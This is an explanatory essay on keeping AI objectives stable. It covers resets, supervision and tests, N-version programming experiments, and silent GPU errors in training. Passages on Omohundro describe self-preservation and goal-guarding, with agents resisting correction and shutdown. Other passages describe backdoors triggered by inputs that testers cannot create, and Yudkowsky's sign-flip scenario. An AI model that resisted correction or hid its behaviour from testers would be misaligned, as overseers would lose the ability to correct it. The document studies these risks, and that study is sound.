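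The institution could therefore wake many copies and give each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could debate the case and criticise one another's summaries, and a majority vote would cancel out random drift. Different briefings make the copies' errors less correlated, but every copy still has the original's weaknesses. Waking more copies does not help against an argument that misleads most of them.

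Finnveden and colleagues consider arguments that systematically corrupt the copies or leave them in permanent disagreement. A sufficiently cautious institution could settle for a safe, second-best decision and use weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from the other copies. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy, or even in technology, so that no new questions came up. That would keep the values stable, but the institution would never find out whether they were right.

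Some jobs, such as scientific research, require long experience, so frequent resets would ruin the work. In these jobs, less experienced copies could supervise the experienced system and approve each new design. They might not follow all the reasoning, but they could still block a catastrophic action. They could also read an accurate summary of what the experienced system now intends, and object if the plan breaks a rule they never wanted anyone to break.

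Testing can miss a system that behaves badly only in situations its testers cannot create. For instance, the system could wait until somebody shows it the two prime factors of a certain enormous number, which it could check by multiplying them. Testers who cannot factor the number could not trigger the bad behavior. Finnveden and colleagues suggest extra supervision for unprecedented inputs, along with tools for inspecting the system's internal computations. They think such inspection tools are more likely than not to become good enough eventually, if an institution is willing to pay for them.

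For a complex set of values, Finnveden and colleagues lean towards having a central source interpret them. Other AI systems would only need to predict and follow its rulings, and supervisors could check the predictions against the real rulings. If every system interpreted the values for itself, systems in different places might slowly come to disagree, perhaps to the point of conflict. A central source is a single point of failure, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several interpreters that settle their differences before anyone acts. Having several helps less if they all come from the same stored mind.

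All these methods need to distinguish drift from learning. Suppose the founders believed that fish cannot feel pain, and scientists later find strong evidence that they can. A judge that has studied the evidence may support changing the fishing rules, while a freshly reset supervisor may treat this as a betrayal of the founders. The safeguards would then be protecting the founders' mistake. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could also suppress changes that come from reflection and new knowledge, which many institutions would want to allow.

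### Agents that guard their own objectives

Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, that an AI system might also protect its objective without any institution telling it to. Suppose a system chooses actions by predicting how well they will serve its goal, and can change its own software. A faster algorithm would help it from then on, but a small change to its goal could make it act badly from then on, as judged by its current goal. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books acquires the goal of burning them, perhaps at the suggestion of an arsonist, and then works against everything it originally cared about.

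Such an agent has strong reasons to protect its utility function, starting by making it explicit. Omohundro expects that designers may leave the goals of early systems buried in a complicated algorithm. A system that can foresee its own modifications would want to state those goals clearly, so that later versions still serve them. If this is right, a capable system in the hard case would move itself into the easy case by making its goals explicit. It could then protect them with the ordinary tools: copies in several places, codes against accidental errors and cryptographic checks against tampering.

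The argument depends on which goal the agent uses to judge the change. Suppose the book lover expects to save 1,000 books if it keeps its goal and to burn 1,000 if it doesn't. By its present goal, keeping the goal scores 1,000 and changing it scores zero. If it instead judged each future by the goal it would have in that future, both would score 1,000, and it would have no reason to resist the arsonist. It might even prefer a goal that took no effort to satisfy.

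The protection can also fail if the objective is badly chosen. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal counter for the games it has won. If its objective is to make the counter as high as possible, it can increase the number without playing, whereas it would gain nothing from tampering if its objective were to win actual games. Storing the first objective with perfect accuracy would not prevent the tampering.

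Omohundro allows three exceptions to the rule that agents preserve their utility functions:

- The function may refer to itself. An agent that values the time its stored utility function spends at zero would do best to set it to zero.
- The function may take up so much memory that deleting parts the agent never expects to use is worthwhile.
- An agent may gain from adding a desire for revenge and showing it to an opponent, because this makes a threat of retaliation credible.

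Omohundro considers the first two unlikely in practice and the third more interesting.

It is less clear that real AI systems would become agents of this kind. Omohundro argues that they would, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles without ending up better off. He expects a self-improving system to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them. But people get by with inconsistent preferences and no explicit utility function, so the pressure to become consistent may be weak or slow. Making goals explicit also requires interpretation, because several utility functions might fit the same inconsistent behavior. If the system picks a poor one, it will then protect that one from change.

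If an agent guards its objective, the redundancy that protects the objective from accidents would also protect it from people trying to correct it. If the maze agent from Hubinger and colleagues' example learned to seek red objects instead of doors, it would have the same reasons to protect that objective as the right one. Omohundro predicts that even a chess robot would resist being switched off, since it can't play chess while it is off.

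### Whether undetected variants spread

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, two critics of attempts to build AGI, argue that no such system could correct itself well enough to stay safe. They describe control as a feedback loop in which a system senses what its parts are doing, models the effects, compares them with reference values and corrects any deviation. Each step has limits, they argue, and the system can track only a tiny fraction of the physical effects of its own parts.

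Ellen and Landry define AGI as self-sufficient learning machinery. It keeps learning new code and replacing worn-out hardware, so new variants of its components keep appearing. Some have side effects that help them last longer or multiply, and these become more common. The correction system removes the harmful variants it can detect, so the ones that spread are those it cannot detect. Ellen and Landry call the long-term result "substrate-needs convergence". The machinery increasingly creates the conditions hardware needs, which are very different from those human bodies need, and they conclude that this would necessarily end in human extinction.

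They add that errors get harder to define at higher levels of a system. Success in correcting errors at the lower levels is therefore little evidence that it can be done at the higher ones. A flipped bit is a bit that differs from its backup, but a virus scanner needs some idea of what malicious programs look like. A neural network may contain a hidden backdoor that changes its behaviour only on one unusual input, and its developers may not know which input to try.

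*AGI and Lock-in* responds to this kind of worry. Diseases evolve because organisms sometimes make mistakes in copying DNA or RNA, which gives natural selection variants to work on. Digital error correction could reduce the probability of copying mistakes to "effectively 0". A rough calculation supports this. If every file carries a 256-bit checksum, an accidental change goes unnoticed about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. Even if 10²⁰ copies went wrong, the expected number of undetected errors would be about 10⁻⁵⁷.

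The reply is convincing for copying errors, but the objection also covers changes from learning. Finnveden and colleagues accept that AI systems would still differ because they work in different contexts and receive different inputs. They expect this variation to be fairly small and rely on resets, supervision and testing to limit it.

Selection also requires inheritance. If every new copy starts from the original file, what a system has learned is not passed on, and a harmful habit cannot spread through copying. If new copies start from the latest trained state, or read notes that earlier copies left, the habit can spread even if it gives a system only a small advantage in producing copies. Suppose one system in a million has a habit that leads it to produce 10% more copies per generation than the others. Its descendants will make up half the population after about 145 generations.

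Resets also weaken the claim that only detected errors can be corrected. A reset replaces the whole state of a system, including harmful changes that nobody has noticed, much as reinstalling a laptop from a clean disk can remove a virus that no scanner recognises. It fails if the saved copy is faulty, or if the harm has already spread elsewhere, such as into the data that will train the next model. It also erases anything useful the system has learned since the copy was made. Near-perfect copying therefore answers the objection well for systems that stay the same, but much less well for systems that keep learning and pass on what they learn.

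The argument does not support the conclusion that extinction is certain. A variant that escapes detection may be harmless, and a harmful one takes over only if it multiplies faster than the others and correction is too slow to stop it. Nobody has measured these rates because the machinery that Ellen and Landry have in mind does not exist. The hope that supervision would keep the remaining variation under control also lacks these measurements.

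### Making a likely error less harmful

Copies, codes and resets are all meant to make corruption rarer. Another approach is to choose an objective that does less damage when an error gets through. *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposes keeping an AI's design far from any design that would produce a hyperexistential catastrophe, meaning a fate worse than death.

Let *V* be a function that scores every outcome according to the full range of human values. An AI that maximises *V* looks for the best outcome, and one that maximises −*V* looks for the worst. The two designs differ only by a minus sign, which computers usually store as one bit. Yudkowsky imagines a cosmic ray flipping the sign, and a programming mistake did reverse a reward in a 2019 training run at OpenAI. Extortion is a second danger, because if an AI with objective *V* can give in to threats, *V*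 also identifies the most effective threat against it.

One apparent fix is to add a decoy, *W*, so that the objective becomes *U* = *V* + *W*. The decoy makes some meaningless event, such as the creation of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it, count as the worst possible outcome. The scores below are invented to show the effect of a flipped sign. The last column shows a coarser objective that gives every bad outcome the same score.

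| Outcome | *V* | *U* = *V* + *W* | Coarse objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Everyone dies and paperclips fill the universe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone dies and the marked paper fills the universe | 0 | −10,000 | 0 |
| A fate worse than death | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| **What the AI seeks if the sign flips** | The fate worse than death | The marked paper | Any bad outcome, with no preference for the worst |

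Yudkowsky explains why the decoy would not last. The AI could work out that nobody would ever make the marked paper if its utility function did not single that paper out. Removing *W* from its successor would make the paper less likely to be made, so *U* gives the AI a reason to remove *W*. This is a further exception to Omohundro's rule that agents preserve their utility functions. Designers could possibly fix this by picking an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting *W* would then not prevent the event, so the AI would have a reason to keep *W*. The event must also be easy to prevent, and designers must choose the weights carefully, or the AI might neglect *V* to prevent the event.

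Yudkowsky's deeper solution is to withhold a full description of human values from an early AI system. The system would carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects that its operators had not approved. If people trained it on labelled examples, they would give death and anything worse the same label. Reversing its objective could still be disastrous, but the system would lack the information needed to find the worst outcome.

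This conflicts with the plan to store values as whole minds. A detailed record of what people care about helps an AI interpret their wishes in new situations, but it also contains the information the AI would need to find the outcomes they would hate most.

The proposal covers only a narrow class of errors. Yudkowsky accepts that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, and that engineers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn the first into the second. The proposal applies most directly to reward functions and explicit utility functions. A trained language model may have no single number whose sign, if flipped, would reverse what it pursues.

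Engineers can use the same idea in simpler parts. If a safety filter stores "block" as 0 and "allow" as 1, one flipped bit can let a harmful message through. The filter could instead store "allow" as a particular 32-bit pattern and "block" as that pattern with every bit flipped, and treat anything other than the "allow" pattern as "block". A single flipped bit could then stop a harmless message, but changing "block" to "allow" would take 32 flips.

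## Experiments with independently written programs

Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that separately written programs will fail together more often than chance, but not how much more often. Engineers were already relying on such programs when John Knight and Nancy Leveson set out to measure this in the early 1980s. Two controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and Swedish railways used a pair to control signals. Some supporters of this approach, called N-version programming, argued that voting among the versions would reduce the need for testing, and someone suggested buying the versions by mail order from hobbyists.

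### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program. The task came from an aerospace company and was a simplified part of an anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points from a simulated radar and checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the answers to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

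Another research team had used the specification in an earlier experiment, and Knight and Leveson rewrote it to remove the ambiguities that team had found. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project with each other. They emailed questions, and if a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, everyone received the correction. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Every student got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson were looking for.

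Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs, using 15 computers intermittently from May to September 1984. They compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, including intermediate ones, and a program failed a run if any result was wrong or if it crashed.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1% of the time. The average was about 700 failures per million inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

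Some coincidences would happen by chance. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and all failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₂₇).

If versions fail independently, version *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, and *P*₀ is the chance that none fails, then the chance that exactly one fails, *P*₁, is the sum over all versions of *P*₀*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ). The chance that two or more fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?*, this gives about 127 coincident failures over a million inputs. The observed number is ten times as high, 100 standard deviations above expectation, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

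Versions from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so the students' shared teachers do not explain the result. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a version from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely never have failed on the same input.

### Which mistakes coincided

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved more than one version. Some of the others were typing errors. One student typed the wrong index in a line of code, so the program used the coordinate of the wrong point and failed 1,297 times.

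The shared mistakes were subtler. Several conditions depend on whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed whenever the second did.

Four students made another mistake, comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. With exact arithmetic the two comparisons are equivalent, but computers round numbers, and close to 0 or 180 degrees quite different angles have almost the same cosine. The mistake caused each of the four versions to fail between 71 and 206 times. It caused more than one version to fail on the same input only eight times, presumably because the rest of the code handled the borderline cases differently.

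In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that different logical errors in separate programs caused failures on the same inputs. They concluded that some special cases are difficult to handle in several parts of the solution. For example, three points in a line could cause errors in one program's calculation of an angle and another program's calculation of a circle. Comparing the source code of two versions is therefore a poor way to judge whether they will fail on the same inputs.

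The choice of task may have made the coincidences more common. Bishop points out that the launch specification has many steps that combine several conditions with "or", which can make even unrelated bugs show up on the same inputs, as with the two filters described earlier. Bishop estimates that this alone could raise the rate of joint failure by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would make the task close to a worst case.

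### The dispute over the result

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the two people who had proposed N-version programming, and from three former students. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avižienis argued that N-version programming is a rigorous process and that the experiment had measured only a "casual programming process" by "classroom programmers". He thought a proper process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his own published definition, and that their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. They conceded that this comparison may be unfair, since the UCLA inputs may have been deliberately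 difficult. The UCLA experiments had also used students. One of Knight and Leveson's programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, but that person's program still failed together with one by a student who had none.

Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had already tested their programs, and that the 200 tests only determined which programs could enter the experiment. They also doubted that more testing would remove the shared faults. The people who write the tests may overlook the same cases that programmers easily overlook, and a study of eight other programs had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures.

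In the critics' own experiment, six UCLA teams had written flight-control software in six programming languages. Only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. But as the cosine mistake illustrates, the number of identical faults does not determine how often versions fail together, and the UCLA researchers had not published any failure rates. Their specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, so Knight and Leveson considered the six designs practically identical. A NASA-led team that included John Kelly, another of the critics, had run a larger experiment with 20 versions from four universities and had also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

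Joseph's last objection was that a vote produces a wrong result only if the wrong answers match, whereas Knight and Leveson counted every input on which most versions failed in any way. They replied that a system that gives no answer when it should has also failed. Whether giving no answer counts as a failure depends on whether stopping is safe. The objection made no difference in this experiment, because a recount with a separate vote on each of the 241 results came out the same.

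The critics had no evidence against the finding on independence, but they were right that a better process helps. Bishop describes a later flight-control experiment that used an improved version of the UCLA method, with a strict procedure for sending every correction of the specification to every team. After acceptance testing, none of the 12 versions had a fault that came from the specification. An average group of three failed about 13 times less often than an average single version, or 58 times less often if the voter could also repair a version's internal values.

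Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, but they never claimed that it does not work. They also noted that their result might not extend to other programs.

### Three ordinary versions or one good one

In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) concluded that several versions of a program are more reliable than one very good version developed for the same money. They are also cheaper in the long run, he concluded, especially if failures are expensive.

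*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that in Knight and Leveson's experiment, an average single version failed 698 times in a million, while an average vote of three failed 37 times, or 19 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million. Voting therefore helped far less than it would have with independent failures, but a company that put all its effort into one version would still have to make it 19 times more reliable than average to do as well.

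That factor may not hold elsewhere. Popov and Strigini (2001), in *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, call Hatton's argument tentative. Hatton takes the gain from a single experiment and assumes that it grows as the versions get better, as it would if they failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues tested this assumption by removing the worst versions from Knight and Leveson's data one at a time. The factor fell from 19 to 7 after four removals and later rose, unevenly, to 92 after fifteen. In the NASA data, voting generally helped less when the versions were more reliable. It reduced failures by only a factor of two under the conditions in which single versions failed least, and by a factor of 64 under conditions in which they failed about 170 times as often. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but together the results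 give no reason to expect that voting will help more as programs improve.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, a detail that is also lost in an average. Voting could not have improved on any of those six. But they would have been hard to identify in advance, because a program that fails 700 times in a million has an 87% chance of passing 200 random tests.

### AI coding agents repeat the experiment

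Cost was the main obstacle to N-version programming, and AI has largely removed it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI coding agents, systems that let a language model write, run and correct code. They used five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 different models, and asked each model to write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no program, 5 produced programs that crashed immediately, and 4 produced programs that gave wrong answers in the 200 acceptance tests. The other 48 programs were then tested on a million random inputs.

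More than half of the versions, 27, never failed. The rest did not fail independently. At least two versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected by chance.

One very bad version makes that ratio of less than four look much better than the tenfold excess among the students. This version failed 10,469 times, so often that some of its failures would coincide with those of other versions by chance. It accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, only about 30 would be expected by chance, and the observed number would still be 429.

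Almost all the coincidences came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the AI-written programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), which lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 5 around the point (5, 0) contains them all, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with this mistake will wrongly report that the points do not fit.

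The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from four of the five agent systems. Only the Codex programs had no failures. Ron and colleagues looked at the 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both had failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

They then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. The worst single version failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times.

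The counts that Ron and colleagues report imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. A group of three fails on those inputs whenever at least two of its members have the shared fault, which is the case for 5,406 groups, or 31% of them. The very bad version was easy to outvote, because on at least 10,040 of its 10,469 failures it was the only version that was wrong. The averages can therefore be split into two parts:

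| Average failures per million inputs | Single version | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 inputs of the shared fault | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | Less than 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed nearly all the failures that occurred in only one version, but only a sixth of those caused by the shared fault. Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. However, most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad version that the agents happened to produce.

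A larger vote, using all 48 versions, would have been right on all 419 inputs because only 18 versions had the shared fault. This works only when fewer than half of the versions share a fault.

Even a minority of correct versions can be useful if someone investigates the disagreements instead of just counting votes. If one correct version disagrees with two faulty ones, it loses the vote, but the disagreement gives an engineer a reason to check the circle calculation. Bishop reports that the project with three reactor-protection programs found 31 of 33 known faults by comparing the programs' outputs and analyzing all three programs after every discrepancy. Two other experiments counted a fault as found only if the correct versions won the vote, and they detected a smaller share of the faults.

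### Twelve models and 224 problems

The launch task is a single problem with a lot of geometry. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. Most of the models were small or already a generation old, such as GPT-4.1-mini, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but the pattern of shared failures is more informative.

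Nogueira and colleagues first discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests. They then measured reliability as the proportion of cases in which a single program, or a group of programs voting together, passed all the remaining tests for a problem. A single program scored 0.88 on average, a vote of three scored 0.90 and a vote of five scored 0.91.

To judge whether a gain of 0.03 is large, they calculated how much the same programs would have gained if they had failed independently. The vote of five achieved 44% of that gain, so independent failures would have brought reliability to roughly 0.95. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Different programming languages helped a little, but changing the prompt made hardly any difference, even when the model was asked for an unconventional solution.

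No combination did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.98 by itself, and the best pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97. Hatton asked the same question and reached a different answer. For AI-written code, a developer can often find out easily which model is best, and adding weaker models to a vote can then make the results worse. Voting makes more sense if nobody knows which version to trust.

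The failures were also more alike on difficult inputs, such as the largest or smallest values a problem allows, where a backup would be most valuable.

Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs to find out why they failed. One problem asked whether values on a grid were connected, which depends on how they are arranged. Most of the 34 faulty programs they examined for this problem ignored the arrangement and used overall quantities such as the size of the grid. The 34 programs seemed quite diverse because they failed in 16 different patterns. Programs that share an underlying flaw like this may not fail together on a particular set of tests, but other inputs could make them all fail at once.

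### A fault in the specification reaches every version

In all these experiments the versions were written from a single specification, which is an obvious possible cause when they fail together. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults they found came from it. Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures in their programs to difficult or ambiguous parts of the same specification. They found one real ambiguity, about how to measure an angle when numbers are rounded. The circle condition seems to have been difficult rather than ambiguous, since whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius has only one correct answer.

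Other experiments provide clearer evidence that specifications cause faults. Bishop reports that in an early experiment with reactor-shutdown software, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed most of the programming errors but few of the specification faults, which made up 10 of the 18 faults that remained. In the project with three reactor-protection programs, the researchers found no design errors by the experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland. All the faults came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. Five faults affected only one version, because the teams had filled the gaps differently, and two affected two versions.

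Comparing separate versions can therefore expose an unclear specification, since different teams may read it in different ways, but not a clear specification that is wrong. Suppose the launch specification had given the wrong rule for combining the 15 conditions. All 27 students would have followed it, and the reference program would have used it too. The experiment would have recorded no failures from this mistake, because it counted only departures from the specification. The rates of joint failure in these studies leave out such mistakes.

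Something similar happened in the reactor-protection project. The researchers had three corrected programs that they regarded as perfect, but a later comparison with new versions revealed a fault that all three shared. The fault came from an incorrect acceptance test, which the teams had made their programs match.

An AI system's objective plays the same role as the launch specification. Suppose a company trains three models separately to follow one written description of good behavior, and has them vote on every important decision. If one model misunderstands a passage, the other two can outvote it. But if the passage is hard to interpret, several models may misunderstand it in the same way, as 18 programs did with the circle. If the description itself favors the wrong behavior, models that have learned it better will agree more firmly on the wrong decision. Bishop warns that relying too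 much on diverse software may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification".

One possible remedy is to duplicate the specification as well. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which researchers wrote two independent specifications in a formal language and compared them mathematically before any programming began, to find and repair the differences. For an AI system, two groups could separately write down what it should pursue and then examine where their documents disagree. This would not catch a mistake that both groups made, and it requires the groups to be independent. Kelly and Avižienis, for example, gave their programmers specifications in three languages, but the same person had written all three.

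## Hardware errors recorded in computing clusters and radiation tests

Redundancy should work well against hardware errors, because different chips usually don't share the same defect. But comparing chips' results helps only if the chips do the same work, and in AI training they mostly do different work.

In 2021, engineers at Google and Meta each reported that some processors in their data centres made calculation errors without signalling a fault. One processor at Meta returned 0 when it calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 and dropped the decimals, although the correct answer is 156. The software therefore treated a file as empty and left it out, which caused data loss. At Google, one processor core encrypted text incorrectly but made a matching error when it decrypted the text. The text came out intact on that core, but other cores that tried to decrypt it produced gibberish, so a test that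 encrypted and decrypted text only on the faulty core would have missed the error. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) attribute such defects to ageing silicon and to manufacturing faults that factory tests miss.

The risk grows with the number of chips, and training a large language model uses thousands of them for weeks or months. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. It recorded six cases of silent data corruption in 54 days, or one every nine days on average. These made up 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions to training. Google had such errors every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models.

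These errors are very rare on any single chip. The Llama 3 run used about 21 million GPU-hours, and Meta recorded one case per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or about one per 400 years of running a single GPU.

The true rate is probably higher, because these figures include only errors that somebody noticed. The research blog Computer Architecture Today calls measuring the rate of silent errors a contradiction in terms.

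*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* suggests that a common safeguard, checking for results that are infinite or "not a number", misses nearly all wrong values. A computer returns "not a number" for an undefined calculation such as 0 divided by 0. The researchers, most of them at the chip maker NVIDIA, simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small test programs. Only 1.01% of about 600 million wrong values were infinite or not a number. About half were zeros, often because the defect had stopped the GPU from doing the calculation. The rest looked like ordinary numbers.

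In the simulation, fewer than 40% of the ordinary-looking wrong values differed from the right ones by a single bit, but engineers often model an error as one flipped bit. Errors also tended to recur at regular intervals, such as every eighth or sixteenth value, because one faulty circuit handles many values in turn. Two wrong values from the same chip are therefore not independent, although engineers often assume that errors occur at random places.

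### Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours

ByteDance built a system called AEGIS to find silent errors during training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports its results from 35 million GPU-hours of the company's training jobs, which used up to about 10,000 GPUs at a time. AEGIS confirmed 18 incidents, caused by 13 faulty GPUs. Only three led to a visible training failure, such as a loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text) that was not a number. The other 15 corrupted the calculations without any such sign.

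This is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the rate for Llama 3. However, Meta counted errors that interrupted training. If ByteDance had counted only its three visible failures, its rate would have been one per 12 million GPU-hours.

ByteDance removed faulty GPUs as AEGIS found them, and the number of incidents fell from thirteen in the first half of the period to five in the second. A few faulty chips evidently caused most of the incidents.

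One of these chips sometimes reversed the sign of a number. Lei and colleagues repeated the same matrix multiplication 920,000 times on the faulty GPU. It nearly always returned the correct result, −8.58 × 10²⁰, but occasionally returned one of three wrong answers: a number close to zero, infinity, or a large positive number. When they trained a small language model on the same GPU 50 times with identical settings, only one run differed from the rest.

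Yudkowsky imagined a flipped sign that would make an AI pursue the opposite of its objective. The sign that flipped here was on one of the vast number of intermediate results in training, so it did not reverse what the model was learning to do. The error would have to occur in the reward itself, or in the step that turns the reward into an update, to cause that reversal.

The fault also depended on the size of the inputs. When Lei and colleagues made the inputs larger or smaller, errors appeared only within certain ranges, so a test using values outside those ranges would have missed the fault.

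In another GPU, the memory was at fault. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, in which the system works out how to change the weights. The GPU stored a number during the forward pass, and when it read the number back during the backward pass, one 0 had become a 1. The memory had an error-correcting code that should have repaired a single flipped bit, but the code neither repaired the bit nor reported an error. Lei and colleagues suspect that the protection itself failed. The circuits that apply the code are hardware too, so they can break, as von Neumann's voter can.

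### How AEGIS senses and then confirms an error

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* states that detecting arithmetic errors by repeating every calculation doubles the computation, and correcting them by majority vote triples it. At ByteDance, even detection would have required another 35 million GPU-hours. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%, or about 300,000 GPU-hours.

AEGIS is this cheap because it first runs a quick check and repeats only the calculations that look suspicious. For matrix multiplication, the quick check is a checksum. Take a small example:

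- Matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93.
- The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these two totals gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, the same as before.

If the GPU wrongly produces 23 instead of 22, the first row of the product adds up to 42 instead of 41. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the shortcut takes 100 million multiplications, compared with a trillion for multiplying the matrices.

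Rounding makes the check harder to use. To save time and memory, GPUs train models using numbers with only two or three significant digits, so the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip. The chips keep more digits while adding up each result, and AEGIS calculates its checksum from these figures before they are rounded. Lei and colleagues tested this by adding errors. When the checksum was calculated after rounding, errors had to be about 10,000 times larger to be detected as reliably.

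If the totals differ by more than a threshold, AEGIS saves the relevant rows and later repeats that part of the calculation, usually while the GPU would otherwise be idle, waiting for data from other chips. It then compares the two results bit by bit and reports an error only if they differ. AEGIS raises the threshold after an alarm and lowers it when no more follow, so that ordinary rounding does not create too much extra work.

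AEGIS also uses calculations that GPUs repeat anyway. To save memory, training software often throws away results from the forward pass and calculates them again in the backward pass. AEGIS stores a short fingerprint of the first result and compares it with a fingerprint of the second. If the software does the same operations in the same order, the fingerprints must match exactly, so any difference indicates an error. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents. Checksums and related warnings found the other six, although AEGIS applied them to only a sample of operations to limit overhead. In tests with full checksums, training slowed by 1% to 2.6%.

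Once AEGIS confirms an error, engineers can remove the faulty GPU and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the whole training state.

If a GPU makes the same mistake both times it runs a computation, the results match and the comparison misses the error, as happened with the Google core that decrypted its own faulty encryption. All the faults AEGIS found were intermittent. This may partly be because ordinary tests catch constant faults more easily before a GPU enters service, but repetition is also most likely to miss constant faults.

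Lei and colleagues looked for errors AEGIS had missed in other ways, such as repeating whole training jobs and investigating unexplained crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the network that AEGIS did not cover. They also tried AEGIS on eight machines with known faults, running a training task ten times on each. It detected all eight, while the manufacturer's tests took hours and detected two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the manufacturer, since these machines had entered service only because they passed such tests. No single method within AEGIS detected all eight, but each fault that one method missed was detected by another.

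Repeating a calculation can also expose some software bugs. AEGIS caught a bug that made a program write data outside its allotted memory, so the repeated calculation gave a different result.

### GPUs that start to fail after a year

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a second team at ByteDance, examines 23 GPUs from the company's clusters that had produced silent errors. Tests found about a quarter of the defects before the chips entered service, and another quarter appeared in the first two months of use. Roughly 40% appeared only after about a year. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that long, heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Once a GPU began to make errors, it usually made more of them over time.

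Testing each chip once is therefore not enough. Ageing could also weaken the assumption that chips fail independently, since GPUs that a company buys together and uses equally heavily may wear out in the same few months. A vote among them could still work, because they would be unlikely to make the same mistake in the same calculation, but more of the chips would be faulty at once.

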